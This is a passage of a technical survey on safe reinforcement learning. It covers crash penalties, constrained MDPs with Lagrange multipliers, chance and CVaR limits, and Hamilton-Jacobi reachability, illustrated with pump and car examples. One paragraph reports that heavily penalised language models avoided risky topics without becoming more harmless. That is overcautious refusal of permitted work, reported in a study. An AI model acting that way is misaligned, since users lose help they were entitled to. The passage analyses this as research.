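The lemma assumes exact Q-values, but an agent that does not know the transitions has to estimate them. Thomas and colleagues first consider a cautious model that predicts a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a). They call the model calibrated if the set always includes the true next state. The agent then plans for the worst member of the set:

Q(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in T̂(s, a) of [ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

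Here r̃ is the reward including the penalty. Because the true next state is in the set, this worst-case Q is never higher than the true Q. C is large enough that every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action whose worst-case value reaches that level must be safe. The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value, so its choice is safe whenever at least one action reaches that level.

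The guarantee doesn't apply when the model is too uncertain. For the pump at γ = 0.99, it requires an action with a worst-case value of at least 100. If the model leaves open the possibility that running slowly starts the countdown, neither speed reaches 100, and the theorem doesn't cover the controller's choice. Thomas and colleagues expect this to happen in states far from the agent's experience.

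Their practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts for one episode, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program retrains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward.
3. It recalculates C from the lemma, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far.
4. It simulates runs of H steps from stored states, choosing one of the networks at random for each step.
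5. It updates the Q-function and policy on a mixture of 10 per cent real steps and 90 per cent simulated ones, and gives every failure state a value of −C/(1 − γ).

The agent can thus learn from a simulated fall without actually falling. The short horizon also keeps the required penalty modest. With a horizon of H = 10 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 5 require a C of about 1.63, equivalent to a single penalty of 163.

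In step 5, SMBPO departs from the theory by averaging over the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one, because this worked better in practice. Thomas and colleagues think the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. The theorem therefore does not apply to the algorithm they tested.

They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, called Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, which earned reward for moving forward. The usual versions of Hopper, Ant and Humanoid also give a bonus for each step without a fall, which they removed so that the task reward would not already encourage safety. Each algorithm ran five times from different random starting points, and SMBPO used simulated runs of 10 steps.

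SMBPO earned returns similar to or better than those of four safety methods that learn without a predictive model, with a fraction of their failures during training. This comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because an agent with a model needs fewer real steps to learn and so has fewer chances to fail. MBPO, the same kind of algorithm with C = 0, is a better comparison. It learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but failed more often.

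Thomas and colleagues also fixed C by hand at several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but the agent took longer to learn to earn reward. In theory, any C above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but while the agent is still learning that policy, a larger penalty makes it avoid more of the actions it needs to try.

SMBPO's underlying learning method, soft actor-critic, also rewards the agent for varying its choices, which helps exploration. A setting called the temperature determines the strength of this reward. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that the resulting policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. If the safe action's value is 10 higher than the fatal one's and the temperature is 2, the agent still chooses the fatal action 0.7 per cent of the time. Over 100 such choices, it has a 49 per cent chance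 of choosing it at least once. Above some finite penalty, however, the policy's most likely action is always safe, so designers can train with varied choices and then deploy an agent that always takes the most likely action.

### Penalties that are too small or too large

In published work on self-driving cars, penalties for crashing have often been far too small compared with the reward for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined nine reward functions and compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. The comparison used undiscounted rewards, so discounting of the later crash penalty does not explain the result.

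The two functions that passed still made driving worthwhile at high crash rates. Even a penalty that looks large can be too small. Suppose a 10-kilometre drive earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 minus a penalty P, and staying parked earns 0. With P = 40, crashing earns more than staying parked. With P = 1,000, it earns less, but driving is still worthwhile if the car crashes less than about once every 100 kilometres. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres per crash, P has to be about 10 million. By a similar calculation, even the strictest of the nine functions makes driving worthwhile for someone who crashes 2,000 times as often as the review's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

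A realistic penalty can create the opposite problem early in training. A car that has not yet learned to drive will crash often, so staying parked is its better option, and it may never learn to do anything else. The driving review suggests starting with a good policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the driving improves. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that excessive penalties can produce agents that never reach their goal, so it uses a penalty that increases gradually.

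Large penalties also make neural networks harder to train. *Safe Value Functions* points out that its proof no longer applies once a network estimates the values, because an adjustment for unsafe states can change the estimates for safe ones. For the pump with a 1,000-step delay, an error of 0.01 per cent in a network's estimate of the 2.3 million penalty would be 230, more than twice the whole value of running slowly. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalties can make training updates more erratic and the resulting policy too cautious.

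Whether a finite penalty is large enough also depends on its shape. Suppose that breaking a rule by an amount x earns an extra reward of gx. A penalty of ρx removes the incentive to break the rule once ρ is greater than g. With a penalty of ρx², the agent still does best by breaking the rule by g/(2ρ), which is above zero for any finite ρ. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one generally must be infinitely strong to enforce a limit exactly.

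Language-model training shows the same trade-off even when there is little or no delay. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, compared four penalties for unsafe replies. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 13 to 43 per cent. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often pushed total reward below zero early on and destabilised training, so the developers chose 0.1. *BSO* (2026) reports a similarly narrow range for a method that trains models to be helpful and harmless, with a penalty of 30 working best. Much smaller penalties barely reduced harmful answers, and penalties of 40 or more gave worse results because the model avoided risky topics without becoming more harmless.

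### Letting the agent find the penalty

To use the lemma, a designer needs to know H*. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to have the agent find the smallest sufficient penalty by itself. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at an acceptable state or in an unsafe one, where the agent receives the penalty once. They show that the optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending if the reward there is below both r_min and

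(r_min − r_max) · D / κ

The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of the task, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, we find the largest difference in any state between their chances of ending safely, and κ is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Taken literally, this definition makes κ zero whenever two policies are equally safe in every state, so such pairs have to be left out. Controllability is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on luck.

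Without discounting, the required penalty grows in proportion to the delay instead of exponentially. A deterministic task that lasts at most 1,000 steps, with rewards that differ by at most 1, needs a penalty of about 1,000.

In the simplest example, the agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and every step costs 1. With no extra penalty, the agent ends the task in the unsafe state because that costs 1 instead of 2. Here D is 2 and κ is 1, so the formula requires a penalty greater than 2, which is the exact threshold in this example.

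A smaller penalty is enough for some task rewards, although the paper states that it always makes the optimal policy unsafe. If the final step to the goal has a reward of 1 instead of -1, for example, the formula requires a penalty above 4. But the safe route then has a total reward of 0, so a penalty of 3, or even 1, is enough.

Calculating D and κ would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical algorithm assumes that κ is 1 and sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated for any state. If the agent still ends up in unsafe states, its lowest estimate falls and the penalty rises.

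Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the learned penalty in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Over 70 runs, small fixed penalties led to more failures and large ones to slower learning, while the learned penalty gave a good balance between the two. They also tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less often than an agent trained normally and two trained with a limit on total cost. It also earned less reward, partly because the reward favoured heading straight for the goal.

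The agent learns the penalty by failing, which is a serious drawback when failures are slow and expensive. In the pump example with γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, no state is worth more than 200, so with accurate estimates each breakdown can raise the penalty by at most about 200. The controller would have to break the pump more than 11,000 times before the penalty reached the required 2.3 million.

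The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest weighting the penalty so that breaking a vase is penalized less than injuring a child, but they did not test this. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that still uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty and applies it to unsafe transitions. This version works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The paper reports that it produced safe policies in complex simulated control tasks.

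## Limits on expected cost, on probability and on the worst cases

A penalty requires designers to express a disaster in units of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of 100 for collisions may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. Designers can instead leave the reward unchanged, record harm as a separate cost and limit that cost. They then choose how much harm to accept, and training determines how heavily to weigh it against reward.

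The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), of which Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment. It adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c(s, a) for each step and a budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. For the pump, the cost is 1 on the step when it breaks and 0 on every other step. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget.

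The cost can have its own discount factor, as in the definitions collected in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). This can avoid the very large penalties needed when a breakdown is far away. In the pump example, with the breakdown 1,000 steps away and γ at 0.99, the single penalty had to be about 2.3 million because discounting shrank it. If the cost is not discounted, a penalty of 100 per breakdown is enough, because running fast earns only 100 more than running slowly (200 compared with 100).

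### A penalty that sets itself

The most common way to solve a CMDP uses a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as the price of one unit of cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

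The multiplier λ rises while the expected cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. The step size η determines how quickly λ changes.

With a ten-step delay and γ = 0.9, running the pump fast has a return of 13.03 and running it slowly has a return of 10. Suppose the budget is 0.01 breakdowns per run, η is 0.5, and the cost is not discounted. Suppose also that each round starts with an intact pump and that the controller always finds the best policy for the current λ.

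| Round | λ | Choice | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0 to 2.97 | fast | +0.495 |
| 8 to 95 | 3.465 to 3.03 | slow | −0.005 |
| 96 | 3.025 | fast | +0.495 |
| 97 to 195 | 3.52 to 3.03 | slow | −0.005 |
| 196 | 3.025 | fast | +0.495 |

From then on, the controller breaks the pump once every 100 rounds, which uses up the budget exactly. The best single policy matches this rate on average by running fast with probability 0.01, chosen at random at the start of each run. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that under suitable conditions, penalizing the cost in the reward achieves the same best return as imposing the limit directly.

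With the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the controller broke seven pumps before it first ran one slowly. The controller also never settles on one policy. An engineer who stopped training at round 96 would get a controller that always breaks the pump. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such oscillation as a widely recognised problem. One remedy adjusts λ according to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this idea by estimating and compensating for disturbances. These methods make training steadier but don't change what the budget allows.

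In 2017, Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which became a standard point of comparison. CPO keeps each change to the policy small and approximately enforces the limit at every update. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that CPO, Lagrangian methods and a later method called FOCOPS all limit expected cost.

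### What a budget permits

Suppose each catastrophe costs 1 and the budget is an expected cost of 0.01 per episode. A policy that causes a catastrophe in one episode out of 100 stays within the budget. Over 1,000 episodes, it causes ten catastrophes on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.996 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require a budget of about 0.00001 per episode.

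Discounting the cost makes the limit weaker still. With a discount factor of 0.99, a guaranteed catastrophe at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a policy that always causes it stays within the budget. The same is true of any single catastrophe 459 or more steps away. In practice, software often discounts costs during training even when the stated budget applies to the undiscounted total. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe this mismatch in the programs they tested, on tasks that last up to 1,000 steps. Their own method uses a cost discount of 0.99.

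A limit on average cost also lets low costs early in a run offset high costs later, and low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, as Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A robot may therefore enter a narrow passage near people, where a collision is likely, and still keep its expected cost, calculated from its starting point, within the limit.

Stricter limits address different parts of this problem. The table below applies them to two policies for the pump. The first runs the pump fast in 1 out of 100 episodes, and in those episodes it breaks the pump after 10 steps. The second runs the pump fast in every episode, but the pump takes 500 steps to break.

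| Limit | Fast in 1 run in 100 | Always fast, long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.01 | allowed | ruled out |
| Same, with costs discounted at 0.99 | allowed | allowed |
| Expected future cost at most 0.01 in every state reached | ruled out | ruled out |
| Probability of failure at most 0.01 | allowed | ruled out |
| Probability of failure 0 | ruled out | ruled out |
| Average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs at most 0.01 | ruled out | ruled out |

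### A limit at every state

The simplest limit of this kind caps the cost of each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, so it calculates a cap for each step from the remaining budget and time. Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting a run's total cost is equivalent to capping each step at whatever remains of the budget. An agent that has incurred 20 of its 25 allowed units of cost can incur at most 5 on the next step. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the budget similarly, but requires the expected cost of the rest of the run to stay within what is left.

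A cap on the current step's cost does little to prevent delayed harm. The pump incurs no cost until it breaks, so the cap, like any one-step check, doesn't rule out the earlier actions that lead to the break.

Gan and Mandal instead limit the expected discounted future cost. Their limit applies after every sequence of events that the policy can produce, and its size can depend on the current state. It rules out the pump policy with the 500-step delay, even though discounting reduces the breakdown's cost to 0.0066 at the start. The pump later reaches a state one step from breaking, where the expected future cost is close to 1, and the limit forbids any policy that can reach such a state. The designers don't have to list the irrecoverable states, because each of them eventually leads to a violation.

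The agent may need memory to earn as much reward as possible under this limit. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where a risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other states. An agent that considers only its current state can never take the risky action, because it might have come from state 1, but one that remembers its start can take it after state 2, for an average return of γ/2. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Gan and Mandal show how to efficiently calculate a policy with memory that is nearly optimal and exceeds the limits only slightly.

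No policy can meet such a limit if bad luck alone can lead to a state where failure is likely. Once a car's brakes have failed, its expected future cost is high however carefully the driver drove. The designers could allow a higher cost in those states, but they would have to identify them first. Lagrangian methods can also use a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse, and proposes a way to stabilise training.

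### A limit on the probability of ever failing

A chance constraint requires the probability that the agent gets through a whole episode without failure to be at least 1 − δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many robotics requirements naturally take this form, for example, a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle.

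A chance constraint differs from a cost budget when a failure can last for several steps. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden area in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps. Its probability of failure is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. The expected number is never lower than the probability, so a budget of δ on the expected number also keeps the probability at or below δ. But the budget can rule out policies that satisfy the chance constraint, as it would for this robot if δ were 0.1.

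For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the undiscounted expected cost equals its probability, so the chance constraint is no stricter than an undiscounted budget. The constraint prevents designers from overlooking a catastrophe because it is distant, but with δ = 0.01 the agent can still fail in one episode out of 100.

A high average probability of being safe over time does not guarantee a high probability of staying safe throughout an episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a condition on this average, and acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original constraint. A robot that leaves the safe area for one step in every 100-step episode is inside it 99 per cent of the time but fails in every episode.

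Discounting can also weaken a chance constraint. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train an agent to estimate the probability that it will never fail. They discount this estimate to make the calculation stable, which treats the episode as if it might end at any step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pump that is certain to break at step 500 gets a safety estimate of 0.993, because the episode is treated as almost certain to end before the pump breaks.

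Small values of δ also require a lot of data. Mestres and colleagues developed a method that, with high probability, keeps the violation of the limit below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. By their formula, a single training update needs at least 8.8 million simulated episodes to keep the sampling error to 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. They used the method to train movements for a humanoid robot and collision-free flight for a small drone, and the policies worked on the real machines without further training. Some of the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold in these experiments.

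No policy can meet a chance constraint if δ is below ν*, the lowest achievable probability of failure. For the car 45 metres from the pedestrian on a possibly wet road, ν* was 0.01, so no driver can meet a limit of 0.005. For a machine with a constant risk of failing at every step, a limit makes sense only for a fixed period.

### Zero probability

The strictest limit applies to every run that could occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) requires the total damage in a run to stay within a budget Δ with probability 1. If Δ is 0, the agent must never cause any damage.

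When the damage budget Δ is above 0, the agent has to track how much of it is left. In a simple example, going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy without memory can't do this, so Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state.

They then calculate k*(s, a), the smallest budget with which the agent can safely take action a in state s:

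k*(s, a) = max over every possible s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + minₐ′ k*(s′, a′) ]

Taking the maximum means assuming the worst luck, and taking the minimum means assuming the best later choices. If a breakdown is one unit of damage, running the pump slowly requires a budget of 0 and running it fast requires a budget of 1. These budgets don't depend on the length of the delay, so with Δ = 0 the controller runs the pump slowly even if the breakdown is a million steps away. At γ = 0.9 its return is then 10, compared with an average of 10.1 if it ran the pump fast in one run out of 100.

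Castellano and colleagues argue that hard limits can even make learning easier, because an agent that knows which actions are unsafe can look for a good policy among fewer options.

k* depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. When Δ = 0, even a one in a billion chance of brake failure rules out every approach to a pedestrian, as it does under the strictest definition of the safe set. If the car is already moving towards a pedestrian, no policy meets the limit.

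### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, it is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100.

A limit on CVaR therefore prevents many good episodes from offsetting a few terrible ones. But it adds little if a catastrophe always has a cost of 1. If the catastrophe has probability p, and p is no greater than α, the CVaR is p/α. Limiting the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes to 0.01 is then the same as lowering the limit on expected cost from 0.01 to 0.001. CVaR is more useful when some failures are much worse than others.

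Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR for five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot earns reward for its task and incurs a cost for each violation. Every method had a budget of 25 for the mean cost. The table shows the results for one task, PointGoal1, averaged over three or four training runs per method.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
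| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO stayed within the cost budget it was trained for, and it did so by accomplishing very little. Even then, its worst episodes had costs more than five times the budget. On two other navigation tasks, the worst 10 per cent of episodes had costs between 9.8 and 18.2 times the budget.

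Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches, including multipliers that respond to CVaR instead of the mean. On PointGoal1, as they strengthened the limits, the return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. But on three of the four tasks where simulated robots had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, one method kept the worst 10 per cent within the budget in every training run, with high returns. Ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower budget also worked on some of the four tasks.

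They explain that the worst cases can be controlled if the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A robot can learn to move just below a speed limit every time, but a path between hazards may be safe in one layout and not in the next. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because at least one method controlled the worst cases on each speed task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The failures on navigation also don't show that the limit was impossible to meet, since a better method might have found a safe policy. A CVaR limit is impossible to meet if even the policy with the lowest CVaR exceeds it.

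### Caution over long horizons

CVaR can also stop influencing an agent partway through an episode. Suppose the worst 10 per cent of episodes all cost at least 100. If the current episode has cost 5 so far and can cost at most 50 more, it can't be among them, so the CVaR gives the agent no reason to avoid the remaining 50. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes the same indifference in agents that apply CVaR to their return and have already accumulated enough reward.

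Other risk measures give bad outcomes more weight without ignoring the rest. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these measures, the agent's choices become risk-neutral over time, considering only the average return, because discounting makes later rewards too small for their variation to matter. Under one such measure, with γ = 0.99, rewards that differ by at most 1 and a risk aversion of 1, an agent that becomes risk-neutral after 500 steps loses at most 0.054. An agent that is cautious about its discounted return may therefore do little to avoid a disaster 1,000 steps away.

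Risk aversion and discounting also interact over short horizons. In a small grid world, Moghimi and colleagues let an agent choose among six targets with different delays and risks. With γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent chose an even chance of 70 or nothing, and a strongly risk-averse one chose a guaranteed 20. Under hyperbolic discounting, where the weight on rewards falls steeply at first and more slowly later, the risk-neutral agent chose a nearer target with an even chance of 40 or nothing. The strongly risk-averse agent chose the farthest target, with an even chance of 40 or 30. Designers therefore need to choose an agent's level of caution and its discounting together.

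In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) consider how to measure risk for agents that run indefinitely. Static measures assess the total at a fixed time and ignore everything after it, and moving that time to infinity would require unlimited memory. Nested measures combine assessments made at every step. They are consistent over time, so an agent can't later revise its judgement of which of two outcomes is riskier. Rojas and Lee argue that an agent that keeps learning must be able to revise that judgement, and they propose measures based on long-run behaviour instead.

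### Agents that start beyond saving

All these limits cause trouble if an agent starts in an irrecoverable state. Suppose half of the pumps in training are already in the countdown. The expected cost can't fall below 0.5, so with a budget of 0.01 and η = 0.5, λ rises by at least 0.245 in every round. Eventually the ordinary reward has almost no effect on training. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) warn in *Do No Harm* that multipliers which grow this way destabilise learning.

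Engineers commonly avoid the problem by starting training only in states that are clearly safe. But then the agent may rarely see the edge of the safe set and may behave dangerously when it gets there. Vaskov and colleagues instead hold the agent responsible only for harm that it could have avoided. They compare it with a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible:

harm = max(0, violation by the agent − max(0, violation by the default policy))

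Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the violation is measured by the speed of impact. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car hits them at 10 m/s even under full braking, so an agent that brakes at once causes no harm. An agent that waits half a second hits the pedestrian at 14.1 m/s and causes harm of 4.1, the difference between the two speeds. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away, the default policy would have stopped in time, so an agent that hits them at 10 m/s causes harm of 10.

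The comparison has to cover the same situation and the same random conditions, such as the road's grip. If the agent only had to do no worse than the default policy on average, it could crash where braking would have prevented it and compensate by doing better elsewhere. Vaskov and colleagues note that CVaR doesn't solve this, because the agent can make the same trade within the worst share of outcomes that CVaR averages.

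Tests of the method used a simulated rover with uncertain grip and a truck parking a trailer. Both agents sometimes started in states from which the default policy would fail. A limit on the probability of harm worked best for the rover, which caused harm in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 3 to 10 per cent under limits that did not use this definition of harm. A limit on the amount of harm worked best for the truck, which caused harm in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 14 to 23 per cent. The agents with the lowest harm also had the highest success rates.

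The limit was zero harm, so even these agents did not meet it. The method also requires a simulator that can replay each situation with a different policy, and its standard depends on the default policy. For the truck, the default was to brake without steering away, and the trained agents avoided some collisions that this default could not. With a weak default policy like this, the standard permits failures that a better driver would have prevented.

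### Harms that suit a budget

A limit on the average or total is reasonable for the many harms that are minor and repeated. Altman had in mind controllers that must balance delays and losses against the amount of traffic they handle. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The total energy used matters, so the car can use a lot on one hill if enough remains for the rest of the trip. Operators of online services work with error budgets, which allow a certain amount of failure. Gan and Mandal describe how operators who use up this budget may stop releasing new software until the service is more reliable.

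Zero risk is often impossible. Allowing cars on the road, for example, means accepting some risk. A budget sets how much risk is acceptable. Wachi and colleagues add that limits that must hold with certainty usually reduce the reward, so the right choice of limit depends on how much safety the task requires.

Designers can set separate limits for minor harms and catastrophes. A pump controller could have a loose limit on noise and a much stricter one on breakdowns. For breakdowns, the designers should leave the cost undiscounted and set the limit for the whole time the controller will be in use.

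## Measuring how close the agent will come to failure

A limit on total cost suits harms that add up, but safe moments before and after a catastrophe, such as a crash, don't make up for it. Control engineers therefore often score a possible future by its worst moment.

To do this, they give each state s a safety margin g(s), which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. Compare two futures of four steps each:

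| Safety margins | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, −1, 4 | 11 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the sum chooses the future that fails at the third step, while one that maximises the minimum chooses the future that stays safe but is always close to danger.

The safety value function gives the best worst moment that any policy can achieve from a state:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s

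V is zero or positive exactly in the safe set, and its size shows how much room the agent has left. For the car, the margin is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, negative once the car has passed that point. A car that brakes fully from v m/s travels another v²/10 metres, and its margin is smallest when it stops, so V = d − v²/10, where d is the current distance. At 20 m/s, V is 10 from 50 metres away and −10 from 30 metres away. In the second case the margin is still +30, so a check of the margin alone would not detect the danger.

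Suppose the pump's margin is 1 while it works and −1 once it has broken. Then V is 1 for the intact pump and −1 in every countdown state, however long the countdown, because the definition of V does not discount later failures.

Engineers have long calculated this function using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) explains that the standard method works on a grid of states and in practice has handled systems with at most six dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, six dimensions require a trillion points. A walking robot's state has dozens of dimensions, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning to estimate V from experience.

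### A Bellman equation with a minimum

The worst moment from now on is either the present moment or a later one. This gives a Bellman equation with a minimum where the ordinary equation has a sum:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The equation is correct, but an agent can't rely on it to correct a bad estimate. Suppose the controller wrongly starts with V = −1 for the intact pump. Running slowly leads back to the same state, estimated at −1, and running fast leads to a countdown state, also at −1. The update gives min{1, −1} = −1, so the error remains after any number of rounds. In a small problem without randomness, the calculation reaches the right answer if it starts from the margins. But a neural network starts from arbitrary values and makes new errors as it learns, and nothing in the equation raises an estimate that is too low.

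Ordinary value iteration doesn't have this problem, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, restored that property by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

One can read this as an episode that has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. If it ends, its result is the current margin. With γ = 0.99, the wrong estimate for the intact pump rises from −1 to −0.98 in the first round and eventually reaches 1.

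The drawback is that a large safety margin now can outweigh a failure later. If the margin stays at 4 after the fourth step, the failing future above scores 4 − 5γ², while the safe one scores 1 for every γ, so the failing future scores higher whenever γ² < 0.6.

| γ | Score of the failing future | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.55 | Preferred to the safe future |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | Counted as safe |
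| 0.9 | −0.05 | Counted as unsafe |
| 0.99 | −0.90 | Counted as unsafe |

Longer delays need a γ closer to 1. A pump that is certain to break in n steps scores 1 − 2γⁿ, so with γ = 0.99 it counts as safe whenever the breakdown is 69 or more steps away. A designer could compensate by making the failure margin more negative. For a delay of 1,000 steps, the margin would have to be about −23,160, almost exactly the penalty per step that the same delay required earlier.

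In practice, researchers raise γ towards 1 during training. This gradually removes the distortion, but it also weakens the error correction that discounting was meant to provide.

### Repairs to the discounted equation

Two proposals from 2026 keep discounting but choose a formula that can't change a state's sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself. In discrete steps, and written for avoiding failure, their equation becomes

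V(s) = min{ g(s), γ · maxₐ V(s′) }

The failing future scores −γ², which is negative for any γ above zero because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution. In their numerical tests, the boundary where V is zero matched the one from a conventional solver.

Discounting preserves the score's sign but removes most of the other information. If the agent can stay safe for ever, its distant margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state scores 0, whether the agent has a metre or a kilometre to spare. A pump that will break in 1,000 steps scores −0.00004 at γ = 0.99, which is too close to 0 for a neural network with an error of 0.001 to tell the two apart, though an exact calculation could.

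*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a running cost that accumulates over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It proves that the resulting value is negative exactly in the states from which the system can reach a given set. It also measures the error of learned values against a conventional solution on a classical benchmark.

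Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, address a further weakness, which is that news of a failure travels slowly. With one-step updates, a fall at step 50 first changes the estimate for step 49, then the one for step 48, and so on, and each estimate passes its errors to the one before. Their method instead works as follows:

1. It draws a random number of steps n, which averages 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
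2. It takes the lowest margin that the agent actually recorded over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the estimated value of the state where the n steps end. Otherwise it ignores that estimate.

Updates converge as long as δ is below 1, and the result approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. Designers can therefore raise λ to improve accuracy without losing convergence, whereas γ controls both in the equation of Fisac and colleagues. Some distortion remains at any practical setting. With λ and δ both at 0.99, the formula classifies a doomed pump as safe if the breakdown is 167 or more steps away. The older equation does so at 69 or more steps with γ = 0.99.

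Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, pushing it or throwing balls at it. They measured how much of the possible warning time the estimate provided before a failure, and how many of the states that led to failure it wrongly labelled safe. The comparison method uses Fisac and colleagues' one-step equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

| Test | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Missed danger, one-step | Missed danger, λ = 0.99 |
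|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22.1% | 99.98% | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 21.9% | 97.9% | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, balls | 22.6% | 99.4% | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 62.1% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 20.3% |
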